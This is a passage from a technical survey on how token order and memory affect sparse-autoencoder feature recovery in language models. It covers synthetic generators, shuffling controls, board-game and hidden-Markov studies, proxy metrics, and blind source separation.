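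The proof is by contradiction. If all the vectors near the point used the same K latents, the decoder would only be adding up K fixed directions, so the reconstructions would all lie in a flat space of K dimensions. But the vectors spread out in m directions, more than K, so the reconstructions could not match all the vectors.

An SAE can give two nearly identical activation vectors codes that share no latents. Suppose a two-dimensional SAE with k = 1 has one latent pointing at 35 degrees and another at 55 degrees. Two activation vectors of length 1, at 44 and 46 degrees, are only 0.035 apart, but the SAE uses the 35-degree latent for the first and the 55-degree latent for the second. With k = 2 and one latent along each axis, the codes would be (0.72, 0.69) and (0.69, 0.72), which are almost the same.

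The proposition as stated in the main text also allows K to equal m, but the proof does not, and that case has a simple counterexample. If all the vectors lie along a single ray, then m = 1, and one latent reconstructs them all without any switching. "Accurately" also has to mean more than a small error, because even a fixed set of latents has a small error on a small enough patch. *Priors in Time*, as published at ICLR 2026, keeps Proposition 4.1 but omits Proposition 4.2.

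Proposition 4.2 does not refer to position in a text. Its nearby vectors are close together in activation space and may come from different books. Shuffling the tokens leaves every point where it was in that space, so the switching between latents stays the same.

The paper applies the result to text by noting that dimension grows with position, so a budget that is large enough at the start of a text may be too small later on. It also suggests that feature splitting, in which several more specialised latents in a larger SAE replace one latent of a small SAE, may result from the mismatch between SAEs and language.

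Shuffling the vectors doesn't change the best solution, so token order cannot cause feature splitting in it. The splitting would have to come from the single-token distribution or the sparsity constraint. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, suggests it is plausible that the sparsity penalty, which doesn't depend on token order, encourages wide SAEs to learn frequent combinations of features instead of new ones.

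### How context enters a single vector

An activation vector contains information the model has kept from earlier tokens, so the vector for a comma in a French passage can contain a direction for "French". A token-by-token SAE can learn such a feature even from shuffled vectors.

Context also affects which features appear together. Suppose a topic covers 5 percent of documents, all documents are equally long, and two features, A and B, each fire on 40 percent of the tokens in documents on the topic and on 1 percent of other tokens. Within each group of documents, A and B fire independently of each other. Over all tokens, the rate of each feature is

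0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295

and the rate at which they fire together is

0.05 × 0.4² + 0.95 × 0.01² = 0.0081

If the two features were independent, they would fire together at a rate of 0.0295², or 0.00087. They fire together about 9.3 times as often. B is active 27 percent of the time when A is active, compared with 3 percent overall. With a third feature of the same kind, all three fire together about 125 times as often as they would if they were independent.

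Shuffling the vectors changes none of these numbers. The topic lasts for a whole document, and its effect on which features fire together remains after shuffling. Since an SAE's latents can mix features that fire together, a lasting topic can distort what the SAE learns regardless of token order.

A generator can reproduce this effect without memory. It could independently make each vector on-topic with a probability of 5 percent, then draw A and B at the matching rates. The single-token distribution would be the same as for topics that last a whole document, so the best token-by-token SAE would be the same too. The shared random numbers in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator have a similar effect, so their benchmark can include much of how topics affect co-firing, though not how long topics last.

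### More active features later in a text

Position has a similar effect. Suppose A and B each fire on 10 percent of tokens in the first half of every text and on 30 percent in the second half, and are independent at each position. Each fires on 20 percent of tokens overall. They fire together on 5 percent of tokens, rather than the 4 percent we would expect if they were independent across all tokens, because both are more common late in the text.

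If many features become more common later in a text, the number of active features varies more from vector to vector. For example, if the average rises steadily from 20 at the start of a text to 50 at the end, a TopK SAE with k = 35 has about 15 latents too many at the start and 15 too few at the end. Shuffling would hide which vectors came from the end of a text, but those vectors would still need more latents than k allows. A ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is less constrained because its number of active latents can change with the input.

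Lieberum and colleagues measured how reconstruction error changes with position, using JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error was close to zero on the first tokens and then rose quickly. In the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the model adds to, the error kept rising along the sequence and levelled off gradually. For the outputs of attention, which moves information between tokens, it was nearly flat after about 100 tokens. For the outputs of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly.

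These results fit the idea that context makes an activation vector harder to reconstruct, since the error keeps rising for longest where the most context can accumulate. But they do not measure how many features are active. The first few tokens may produce similar vectors across texts, and an SAE could reconstruct those well however many features they contain.

A generator that draws vectors independently could also include this pattern by choosing a random position for each vector and setting the firing rates to match that position.

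### Batches, budgets and buffers

The shuffling argument is about the best solution, but training has to find a solution in steps, each of which adjusts the SAE to lower the average loss on one batch of vectors. If the vectors in a batch come from only a few documents, that average may be far from the average over the whole dataset.

The topic from the earlier example shows how large the difference can be. The table assumes batches of 4,096 vectors, the size Lieberum and colleagues used, and documents of 1,024 tokens.

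| How training fills a batch | Documents to draw on | On-topic vectors per batch, on average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents in order | 4 | 205 | 446 |
| From a shuffled buffer of a million vectors | about 977 | 205 | 32 |
| From a perfectly shuffled dataset | all of them | 205 | 14 |

Without shuffling, 81 percent of batches contain nothing on the topic, and in each of the others, at least a quarter of the vectors are on the topic. On average, these batches still change the SAE in the right direction, but any single batch may change it in a very different one.

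The optimiser can turn this noise into a systematic effect. Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope SAEs using Adam without momentum. Adam divides each gradient by a running root-mean-square of earlier gradients. Suppose a topic produces a gradient of 1 on some parameter in every batch, and Adam moves that parameter by one unit each time. If the gradient is instead 5 in every fifth batch and 0 in between, its average is still 1, but its root-mean-square is √5. The parameter then moves by 5/√5, or about 2.24 units, in every fifth batch, which averages only 0.45 units per batch. An SAE trained with these settings could therefore learn less than half as fast from a topic that comes in bursts as from one that appears evenly in every batch.

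In a BatchTopK SAE, a vector's code also depends on the other vectors in its batch. Suppose k = 2 and a batch contains two vectors, one with candidate latent values of 9, 8 and 7 and another with 3, 2 and 1. The SAE keeps the four largest values in the batch, which are 9, 8, 7 and 3, so the first vector keeps three latents and the second keeps one. If the first vector shares a batch with a copy of itself instead, the four largest values are 9, 9, 8 and 8, and each copy keeps only two latents.

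With BatchTopK, the loss on a vector depends on the other vectors in its batch, so the shuffling argument does not strictly hold. In a large, well-shuffled batch, the cut-off between kept and dropped values hardly changes between batches, so the loss is almost a sum of separate losses for each vector. In a batch from one document, a vector with many active features would often compete for kept values with others that also have many.

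Researchers usually avoid these problems by shuffling. A perfect shuffle would require storing the activations for the whole dataset, so they often fill a buffer, shuffle it and draw batches from it. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, explains that it shuffles because activations from one document are highly correlated, which could make the training data less diverse. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shuffles to avoid unstable training and considers a buffer of a million tokens reasonably uniform. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not improve results significantly, but they did not test this systematically and invited others to investigate.

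The table supports their guess. In this example, a buffer of a million vectors removes most of the excess variation, and a perfect shuffle removes comparatively little more. These are reasons to shuffle as a precaution, but they don't measure how much worse a dictionary gets without shuffling. An experimenter could find out by training two SAEs on the same activations, one in the original order and one shuffled, preferably with planted features so that recovery could be scored. The answer would also matter for comparisons with dictionaries that read earlier tokens. Those dictionaries need sequences in their original order, so a difference in results could come partly from how the training batches are filled.

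### The cost of a long-lasting feature

The sparsity penalty is another reason to suspect that token-by-token SAEs handle long-lasting features badly. A feature such as "this text is in English" holds for a whole passage, so its latent is penalised again at every token. If the total penalty is large, training might favour features that are active only briefly. It might also produce latents that switch on and off within a passage for no apparent reason.

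The cost does add up, but so does the benefit. Take a feature of magnitude m whose direction is at right angles to all others, and an SAE with an L1 penalty and a latent that points exactly along the feature. If the latent has value f, the feature's part of the loss on one token is

(m − f)² + λf

The best value is f = m − λ/2, or zero if m is smaller than λ/2. Using the latent lowers the loss by (m − λ/2)². With m = 5 and λ = 2, the latent has value 4, and the loss falls by 16, from 25 to 9.

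Over a passage of 100 tokens, the penalty comes to 800, but the total loss still falls by 1,600. It would fall by the same amount if those 100 tokens were scattered over 100 different texts, because the reduction depends on how many tokens the feature is active on in total, not on how long it lasts at a time. This still favours features that last, since each occurrence covers more tokens. If the dictionary has room for only one more latent, a feature active on 100 tokens lowers the total loss by 100 times as much as an equally strong one active on a single token.

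Trained SAEs contain some latents that are active very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* studies latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, both in Gemma Scope and in separately trained TopK SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 to 524,000 latents and found a cluster of extremely frequent latents. These results show that SAEs can learn frequently active latents even when training penalizes activity at every token. They don't show that SAEs represent passages well, because a frequent latent need not fire on consecutive tokens.

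The argument is stronger as a claim about code length. A dictionary with memory could record "English" once, at the start of the passage, and not record it again until the language changes. In the example, this would reduce the penalty from 800 to 8. A token-by-token SAE has no memory, so its codes repeat information that earlier codes already contained. This repetition is wasteful, but it doesn't mean that training picks the wrong features.

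A penalty at every token also doesn't explain by itself why latents switch on and off. If a feature has the same magnitude throughout a passage and nothing else changes, the best latent value is the same on every token. For the latent to switch, something has to vary from token to token, such as the competition from other latents. In a TopK SAE with k = 2, a topic latent with a constant value of 4 before selection is active where the two largest values among the other latents are 3 and 1, but not where they are 6 and 5.

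SAEs may also favour local features simply because local patterns are common and make up much of the activation vector. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that SAEs organise around the most frequent n-grams, or short runs of tokens, in their input. It also found that activation vectors were very similar to those the model produces for a single token, and that the vector for the last token read was often close to the best match. An SAE that minimises reconstruction error would then use many latents for particular words and phrases, whether or not longer-lasting features incurred a high penalty.

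The penalty does put long-lasting features at a disadvantage in one situation, when their signal is weak on each token. A brief feature with magnitude 8 on a single token and a lasting one with magnitude 0.8 on each of 100 tokens each contribute 64 to the total squared length of the activations. With λ = 2, a latent for the brief feature lowers the loss by 49. A latent for the lasting feature would never fire, because 0.8 is below the threshold of λ/2 = 1 on every token, so the full 64 remains as error. If the penalty applied once per passage instead, a latent with the value 0.79 throughout would reduce the loss from 64 to about 1.6.

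## What happens to recovery when planted features persist, recur and change?

Adding memory to a generator doesn't change the best token-by-token SAE, as long as the single-token distribution stays the same. But it greatly reduces how much information a million tokens provide about any one feature. Whether memory changes which designs recover features best is still largely untested, because most tests with sequential ground truth don't compare the ordered data with a shuffled version.

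### The simplest generator with memory

A two-state Markov chain is a random switch whose next position depends only on its current one. Let α be the probability that a feature switches on at the next token if it is off now, and β the probability that it switches off if it is on now. Each feature has its own switch, and the generator adds up the directions of the active features as before. Three formulas describe the result:

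firing rate p = α / (α + β)

mean run length L = 1/β

autocorrelation at lag τ = ρ^τ, where ρ = 1 − α − β

The first formula holds because, in the long run, a feature switches on as often as it switches off, so (1 − p)α = pβ. The second is the average wait for an event that has probability β at every token. The third follows because a feature that is on now will be on at the next token with probability 1 − β, and a feature that is off now will be on with probability α. The difference between these probabilities is ρ, and it is multiplied by ρ with each further token. Independent sampling is the special case α = p and β = 1 − p, which makes ρ zero.

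An experimenter would choose the firing rate p and the mean run length L, then solve for the switching probabilities. If p is 1 percent and L is 20 tokens, β is 0.05, α is about 0.0005 and ρ is about 0.95. The gaps between runs average 1,980 tokens.

A million tokens then contain about 10,000 firings, but these come in only 500 episodes. With independent draws, the same number of firings would form about 9,900 episodes, nearly all of them one token long. The difference matters for anything we want to estimate. If we estimate the firing rate from N tokens, the variance of the estimate is

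p(1 − p)/N × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

so the N tokens are worth only

N_eff = N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent draws. This number is the effective sample size, and for a million tokens it is about 26,000. The standard error of the firing rate rises from 1 percent of the rate to about 6 percent.

A dictionary has no single effective sample size. The figure of 26,000 applies only to the firing rate. To learn a feature's direction, an SAE has to separate the feature from everything else in the vector. If the other features change at every token, the feature appears against 20 different backgrounds in an episode's 20 vectors, and all 10,000 firings are useful. If the other features last as long as this one, an episode shows little more than one background.

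Memory also makes features absent from most short texts. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* trains its autoencoders on contiguous sequences of 256 tokens. If the data came from the chain above, only 13 percent of such sequences would contain the feature, compared with 92 percent under independent sampling.

### Recurrence, topics and drifting magnitudes

The autocorrelation of a two-state chain falls too fast to resemble text. At lag 64 it is down to 4 percent of its lag-1 value, whereas the persistence score of latents in natural documents was still at 26 percent. (For planted features at right angles with constant magnitudes, the score and the autocorrelation are the same thing.)

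A second switch brings the two closer. Suppose a context is on for 5 percent of tokens and lasts 1,000 tokens on average. The feature's own switch is on 20 percent of the time, in runs of 20 tokens, and the feature fires only when both switches are on. Its firing rate is 0.05 × 0.2, which is again 1 percent, and its mean run is still just under 20 tokens, but now the feature recurs. The table gives the probability that the feature, having fired on one token, also fires a given number of tokens later.

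| Generator | 1 token later | 20 tokens later | 100 tokens later | 1,000 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One switch | 95% | 36% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Feature switch and context switch | 95% | 41% | 18% | 8% |

With the context switch, the autocorrelation at lag 64 is about 20 percent of its lag-1 value, much closer to the 26 percent in real documents. But the switch also lowers the effective sample size. A million tokens still contain about 500 episodes, but these fall within only about 50 contexts, so the tokens estimate the firing rate about as precisely as 2,600 independent draws would.

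The experimenter plants a topic by letting several features share one context switch. These features then fire together more often than they would by chance, so a comparison using independently drawn vectors has to include the same co-firing, for instance by drawing a new context for each vector.

Magnitudes can drift as well. If a feature's magnitude is μ + σε_t, with negative values set to zero, the experimenter can let the noise follow

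ε_t = φ ε_{t−1} + √(1 − φ²) ξ_t

where ξ_t is a new standard normal number at every token. Because φ² and 1 − φ² add up to 1, ε_t is standard normal for any φ, provided the first one is. A φ near 1 makes the magnitude change slowly, but the distribution of magnitudes over all tokens stays the same.

### Changing only the order

The same formula could give SynthSAEBench a memory. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso decide which features fire by computing

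g = Fε + √δ ⊙ η

where ε holds the shared random numbers, η is the private noise, and F and √δ scale them for each feature. If every entry of ε and η drifts with its own φ, each vector taken by itself has exactly the distribution it had before, including the correlations and the hierarchy. Slow entries in ε act like topics, and slow entries in η make individual features persist. Setting every φ to zero gives back the standard benchmark. The generator would also remain fast, since it could advance thousands of sequences in parallel, one token at a time.

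A feature fires only when g exceeds a threshold, so its runs are much shorter than φ suggests. If all the noise behind a feature with a firing rate of 1 percent drifts with φ = 0.95, its runs average 3 tokens, and runs of 20 tokens need a φ of about 0.999. When several siblings in the hierarchy would fire at once, the benchmark picks one at random. That choice has to persist too, or "dog" and "bird" will keep replacing each other while "animal" stays on. If every two-state switch starts in the off position, the feature from the worked example is on for only 0.92 percent of tokens in sequences of 256, because it needs time to reach its long-run rate. Turning each switch on at the start with probability p avoids this.

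The safest way to change only the order is to generate the sequences once and shuffle a copy, so that both datasets contain the same vectors. The shuffle has to mix vectors from different sequences. If it only rearranges tokens within each 256-token sequence, the token after an active one is still active 14 percent of the time in the one-switch example, when it should be 1 percent. A design that uses neighbouring tokens could exploit this remaining correlation.

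Shuffling also works as a control when the planted directions rotate over a text. But then there is no single direction to compare a latent with when computing the MCC, so the experimenter has to score the latent against the direction that applied at each token.

### Planted dynamics

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, plant effects of one feature on another. With a lag of one token, the list of feature values z_t follows

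z_t = B z_{t−1} + M z_t + ε_t

and the activation vector is a linear transformation of z_t. The matrix B contains effects from the previous token, M contains effects within the same token, and ε_t is new noise. If "appeals" has the value 2 on one token and its coefficient on "affirmed" is 0.5, it adds 1 to "affirmed" on the next token.

Their method learns an encoder and a decoder together with estimates of B and M. It kept an MCC of about 0.9 when trained on 50 million samples in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. This MCC is the correlation between true and recovered feature values, so it isn't comparable with the cosine-based scores on SynthSAEBench. An earlier causal method, IDOL, ran out of memory above 200 dimensions.

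The method relies on the order of the test data, but the experiment does not vary that order. It compares the method with other causal methods, not with an SAE trained on the same sequences. Unlike the usual generators, this one uses an invertible transformation, so there is no superposition, and its feature values are not sparse. An SAE relies on sparsity, so it would have little information for identifying the features.

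The same researchers ran a second test on real activations, using texts with a known pattern, such as legal documents that begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED". They scored each method by dividing the coefficient linking the two concepts by the standard deviation of all coefficients, so a high score means the link stands out. Their method scored 19.95 on legal text, and a regression fitted to the latents of an ordinary SAE scored 0.54. The scores were 8.63 and 0.94 on XML, and 2.66 and 0.74 on emails. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because their method penalises every coefficient in B, which pushes most of them towards zero and lowers the standard deviation. The regression, as they describe it, has no such penalty.

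*Crosscoding Through Time* introduces TempBench, a panel of two synthetic and four real-world tasks for testing how dictionaries handle temporal structure. According to its abstract, temporal crosscoders, which learn one code for several positions, outperformed conventional SAEs and other temporal designs on both synthetic tasks. The comparison with conventional SAEs is directly relevant to whether rankings depend on sequential data. But crosscoders differ from SAEs in other ways besides access to neighbouring tokens, such as how many vectors each code has to reconstruct. Measuring how much of the lead comes from token order would require repeating the comparison on shuffled copies of the same data.

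### Board games

Language models trained on lists of chess or Othello moves are a middle case between planted features and natural text, because the model is a real network but the state of the board is known at every move. Much of that state persists. A knight on f3 stays there until it moves or the opponent captures it, and an Othello disc never leaves the board, although it can change colour.

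In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs for each of two models, one trained on 20 million random legal Othello games and the other on 16 million human chess games. They listed every combination of piece and square, 768 for chess and 128 for Othello, and scored the SAEs on coverage and board reconstruction. For coverage, they took the best F1 that any single latent achieved for each combination and averaged these scores. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that were at least 95 percent precise for some combination, then predicted the boards of another 1,000 games from those latents alone.

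| Score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because many latents respond to common arrangements of pieces. Suppose 100 boards have a knight on f3, and ten latents each fire on a different ten of them and on no other boards. Together the latents identify the knight perfectly, but the best single latent has a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18.

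The linear probes show that the activations contained nearly the whole board, so the SAEs missed information that was there. But the test doesn't show whether persistence contributed. Karvonen and colleagues used only the activations from the token just before White's move, and every SAE they trained processed each token separately, so the comparison made no use of the order in the games.

Firing rates also change over a game. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that dictionary features in an Othello model fire more often as the board becomes more complex. A generator modelled on Othello would therefore need both persistent features and firing rates that depend on position.

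Order does enter the scoring in a later Othello study. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activation vector travels between consecutive moves,

d_t = ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖

The researchers compared each distance with the average for the same move number in 2,000 legal games, which removes the effect of position. Their detector compares the four steps starting at a move with the four before it and gives a high score if the steps become unusually short. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When they measured distances between SAE codes instead, this rose to about 75 percent with the best of eight SAE designs, a Gated SAE.

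The sequence of codes from a token-by-token SAE can contain usable information about change, even though training never compares one code with the next. The experiment did not test recovery, because the researchers knew when a violation occurred but had no planted direction for it. They also did not train any SAE on shuffled activations.

### Hidden Markov models

In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state follows a Markov chain and produces a visible symbol at each step. A transformer trained to predict the symbols has to infer what it can about the state, while the experimenter knows the true state at every step.

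*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences of 40 symbols from a model with four hidden states. The symbols usually reveal the state in the easy version and reveal less in the medium and hard versions. The analysis groups activation vectors into four clusters, matches the clusters to the states and counts how often one cluster follows another. It compares these counts with the true transition probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

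| Source of the clusters | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| SAE codes | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Activation vectors of an untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Activation vectors, with the recovered states shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

The SAE did not help in any version, and it made the transitions harder to recover in the medium and hard versions. This is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because the study trained a single configuration, with 128 latents, on only about 19,000 activation vectors. The untrained transformer is a more informative comparison, because it did nearly as well as the trained one in the easy version. Recovering the right transitions in that version is therefore little evidence of what the model has learned.

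This study comes closer than the others to varying token order. Shuffling the recovered states confirms that the score depends on order, but the shuffle happens after the SAE is trained. The study also repeats the experiment with a second set of transition probabilities and finds the same decline from easy to hard. However, the second set changes the single-token distribution as well as the order, because one state's long-run share of tokens rises from just under 10 percent to about a quarter.

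The planted quantity can be a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, instead of a switch. Transformers trained on data generated by hidden states can represent such beliefs. With three states, the possible beliefs form a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of 432 possible tokens and trained a small transformer on it. TopK SAEs with 256 latents split each belief among several latents, which fired in different regions of the triangle. After grouping latents with similar directions, Levinson could match one group to each of the five processes. The groups explained 31 to 89 percent of the variance in the true beliefs, with an average of 61 percent.

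These figures come from the best of many settings, so they are probably optimistic. They also show a problem with the usual scores, such as the MCC, which pairs each feature with one latent and would penalise a dictionary that spreads a belief over several latents, even if the group describes it well. The beliefs depend on the order of tokens in Levinson's data, but the study did not vary that order.

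Formal languages are a related source of ground truth, and finite-state machines generate the simplest of them. Abdullah X cites a study in which Tamkin and colleagues built sparse discrete codes into a network and trained it on a finite-state-machine task. They could then control the network's state through the codes. Because the codes were part of the network from the start, the study doesn't test whether a dictionary trained afterwards can find features that a network learned on its own.

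### What independent draws cannot rank

Memory is most useful when the current activation vector is ambiguous. For the feature with a firing rate of 1 percent and runs of 20 tokens, if the current vector is ten times as likely to occur with the feature on as with it off, the probability that the feature is on is about 9 percent from this vector alone. A dictionary that also kept track of whether the feature was on at the previous token could revise that probability to 99.5 percent if it was on, or 0.5 percent if it was off.

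With independent draws, the answer is 9 percent regardless of the previous token, and a design that uses order may even do worse than a token-by-token SAE. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* adds a training reward for similar codes on neighbouring tokens. In the Markov example, an active feature is still active on the next token 95 percent of the time, so the reward usually favours correct codes. With independent draws, it is still active 1 percent of the time, and the same reward favours wrong codes. A design that can learn how much to carry forward, such as the one in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, would do best to carry nothing, which would make it an ordinary SAE with some unused parameters.

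A low score on SynthSAEBench therefore doesn't count against such a design on text, and a tie doesn't show that order is useless.

Sequential tests can be unfair in the other direction, by favoring designs whose assumptions match the generator. The autocorrelation of a two-state chain falls by a constant factor per token, exactly as a design with one carry-over coefficient per latent assumes. Such a design might perform best on data from this chain but lose its advantage when features recur after long gaps. A convincing test would include several kinds of dependence, preferably some that none of the designs assume.

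### Proxy metrics that inherit the limit

On real language models, researchers have to use proxy metrics, which score an SAE without knowing the true features. Chanin used SynthSAEBench to test whether three of these metrics rank SAEs in the same order as the true recovery scores. The 35 SAEs tested covered five token-by-token designs at seven levels of sparsity each.

Sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a concept, tracked the MCC reasonably well. For concepts the dictionary could at least partly capture, the rank correlation between the two was 0.48 to 0.87 (1 means identical rankings). Sparse probing was worse at distinguishing strong SAEs. With 16 latents, probes on nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99 percent accuracy, although the SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

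The other two metrics remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether removing the latents for one class leaves related classes intact. Its correlation with the MCC was −0.03 at its usual setting. Spurious correlation removal tests whether removing latents can correct a classifier that has learned a misleading association. Its correlation with the MCC was 0.65 when 10 latents were removed and −0.64 when 500 were removed. Even with 10 removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

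The last two metrics failed under simple conditions, which is a good reason to distrust them elsewhere. The positive result for sparse probing is narrower, because it covers only SAEs that process each token separately, tested on independent draws. It doesn't show whether the metric can distinguish a good record of a lasting feature from a bad one.

Suppose a feature is always on for episodes of 20 tokens, and two latents each fire on 16 tokens of every episode and nowhere else. One fires on the first 16 tokens, while the other drops out at four random positions. The two latents have the same F1 score, and a probe that reads one token at a time is equally accurate with either. The first latent shows each episode as one continuous run, while the second makes it look like several. A metric that never compares neighbouring tokens can't detect this difference.

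### How to score a sequential test

Training and test data should come from different sequences. Chanin splits activation vectors into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, which is fine for independent draws. If the vectors came from sequences, a random split would put at least one immediate neighbour of a mid-episode test token in the training set 96 percent of the time. A probe could then score well by matching test tokens to episodes in its training data. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by using separate games for training and testing, and Abdullah X by assigning each whole sequence to one set.

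Error bars should reflect the number of episodes, not the number of firings. Suppose a latent fires on 80 percent of the 10,000 tokens where the feature is on in the worked example. If these tokens were independent, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points. But if the latent fires throughout some episodes and not at all in others, there are only 500 separate successes and failures, and long episodes count for more than short ones. The standard error is then about 2.5 points, six times as large, and a 2-point difference between two designs that looked decisive under the first calculation could easily be due to chance.

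Even episodes are not independent of each other when they share a topic. To account for this, the experimenter can resample whole sequences at random, recompute the score each time and use the spread of the results as the error. The sequences must be long enough to contain a whole context, or at least must not share one.

Scoring episodes as well as tokens also helps. A latent that fires once in every 20-token episode has a token recall of only 5 percent, but it detects every episode. The two scores could differ a lot in real models, where conceptual latents often fire at scattered positions. For designs that carry information forward, it is also useful to check the ends of episodes. A latent that switches on one token late and off three tokens late in a 20-token episode has a recall of 19/20 and a precision of 19/22. Its F1 of 0.90 doesn't show that all the false alarms come after the feature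 has ended.

The shuffled control requires training every design twice, once on the sequences and once on the shuffled copy. Shuffling only the test data is not enough, since that would just disrupt a dictionary that had learned to rely on order. Shuffling blocks of tokens instead of single tokens can also show which timescale matters. For instance, shuffling blocks of 100 tokens keeps most 20-token episodes whole but breaks up a context of 1,000 tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* does something similar with joined sentences, which keep each sentence whole but break up documents.

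Suppose a design that uses order reaches an F1 of 0.90 on the sequences and 0.80 on the shuffled copy, while a token-by-token SAE reaches 0.82 on both. The design leads the SAE by 0.08 on the sequences because it gains 0.10 from order, which more than offsets its 0.02 deficit on the shuffled copy. An experimenter who ran only the independent test would have rejected the design that performs better on sequences.

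## Why can dependence across tokens help identify features?

Memory helps detect whether a known feature is active, and it can also help find the feature's direction in the first place. A direction is identifiable if the data's exact distribution determines it uniquely, ignoring sign, scale and place in the list. For some signals, many candidate directions fit the single-token distribution, but only one also fits the order of the tokens. The proofs come from signal processing and statistics, and they rest on assumptions that features in language models probably violate.

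### Separating signals by their autocorrelation

Blind source separation is the task of recovering signals from mixtures of them. For example, if two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, each microphone picks up a different mixture of the voices. In a language model, the features correspond to the voices, and the dimensions of the activation vector correspond to the microphones.

Miettinen, Illner and colleagues (2014), in *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices*, write the mixture, after subtracting its mean, as

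x_t = Ω z_t

where z_t lists p signals and Ω is an invertible p × p matrix, so there are exactly as many signals as dimensions. Each signal has a variance of 1, and different signals are uncorrelated at every lag.

The first step is whitening, a linear transformation that gives the mixture a variance of 1 in every direction. After whitening, only a rotation R is still unknown. The covariance can't reveal it, because R I Rᵀ = I for every rotation. The covariance between neighbouring tokens is more informative:

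E[x_t x_{t+1}ᵀ] = R Λ Rᵀ

Here Λ is a diagonal matrix of the signals' lag-one autocorrelations. Let these be 0.9 and 0.2, with the first signal pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and the second along (−0.6, 0.8). The lagged covariance matrix has the rows (0.648, 0.336) and (0.336, 0.452). Multiplying it by (0.8, 0.6) gives (0.72, 0.54), which is 0.9 times the same vector. Multiplying it by (−0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.12, 0.16), which is 0.2 times that vector. Multiplying it by a vector in any other direction, such as (1, 0), changes the vector's direction. The two signal directions are therefore the eigenvectors of the lagged covariance matrix, which can be estimated from the mixture alone. Recovering the directions this way is known as AMUSE, short for Algorithm for Multiple Unknown Signals Extraction.

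If both autocorrelations were 0.9, the matrix would be 0.9 times the identity. Every vector would keep its direction, and the signals would stay mixed. Independent sampling also leaves the signals mixed, because it makes every autocorrelation zero.

Autocorrelations that are merely close cause trouble too. If the estimated covariance between the two signals is off by e, the recovered directions tilt by an angle θ with

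tan 2θ = 2e / (ρ₁ − ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the autocorrelations. An error of 0.01 tilts the directions by less than 1 degree when the autocorrelations are 0.9 and 0.2, but by 32 degrees when they are 0.90 and 0.89. The tutorial *Blind Source Separation* (2016) likewise warns that separation is possible in theory but unreliable in practice when signals have similar spectra.

SOBI, or Second Order Blind Identification, reduces the risk by using several lags. It looks for the rotation that makes all the lagged covariance matrices as close to diagonal as possible. In the previous section's two generators with memory, a feature with one switch and a feature with an added context switch both have a lag-one autocorrelation of about 0.95, so AMUSE could hardly separate them. At lag 100, their autocorrelations are 0.006 and 0.17, so including that lag helps SOBI separate them. SOBI fails only for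 signals whose autocorrelations match at every lag it uses, as *Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation* (2018) points out.

Neither method needs the signals to have a particular distribution. Independent component analysis (ICA), which separates signals without using their order, works only if at most one of them is normally distributed. Features that are zero on most tokens have values that are far from normally distributed, so in this square setting ICA could find them in shuffled data. Order would help more with features that are active on most tokens and have roughly normal values, since sparsity does little to identify those. Some dense latents in real models, such as those that track position, might be of this kind.

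*Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage* (2026) concludes from such comparisons that the statistics a method uses determine what it can identify, while the algorithm mainly affects how accurate the estimate is. A token-by-token SAE never uses a lagged covariance.

### More signals than dimensions

With more features than dimensions, whitening no longer reduces the problem to a rotation. But each lagged covariance matrix is still a sum with one term per signal,

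C_τ = Σ ρ_r(τ) d_r d_rᵀ

where d_r is the direction of signal r, scaled so that the signal has a variance of 1, and ρ_r(τ) is its autocorrelation at lag τ. The directions stay the same at every lag and only the weights change, so we can ask whether just one set of directions fits all the matrices.

Lagged covariances cannot identify the directions of three signals in two dimensions, however many lags are used. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix contains three separate numbers, and any three different directions, with suitable weights, can produce any such matrix.

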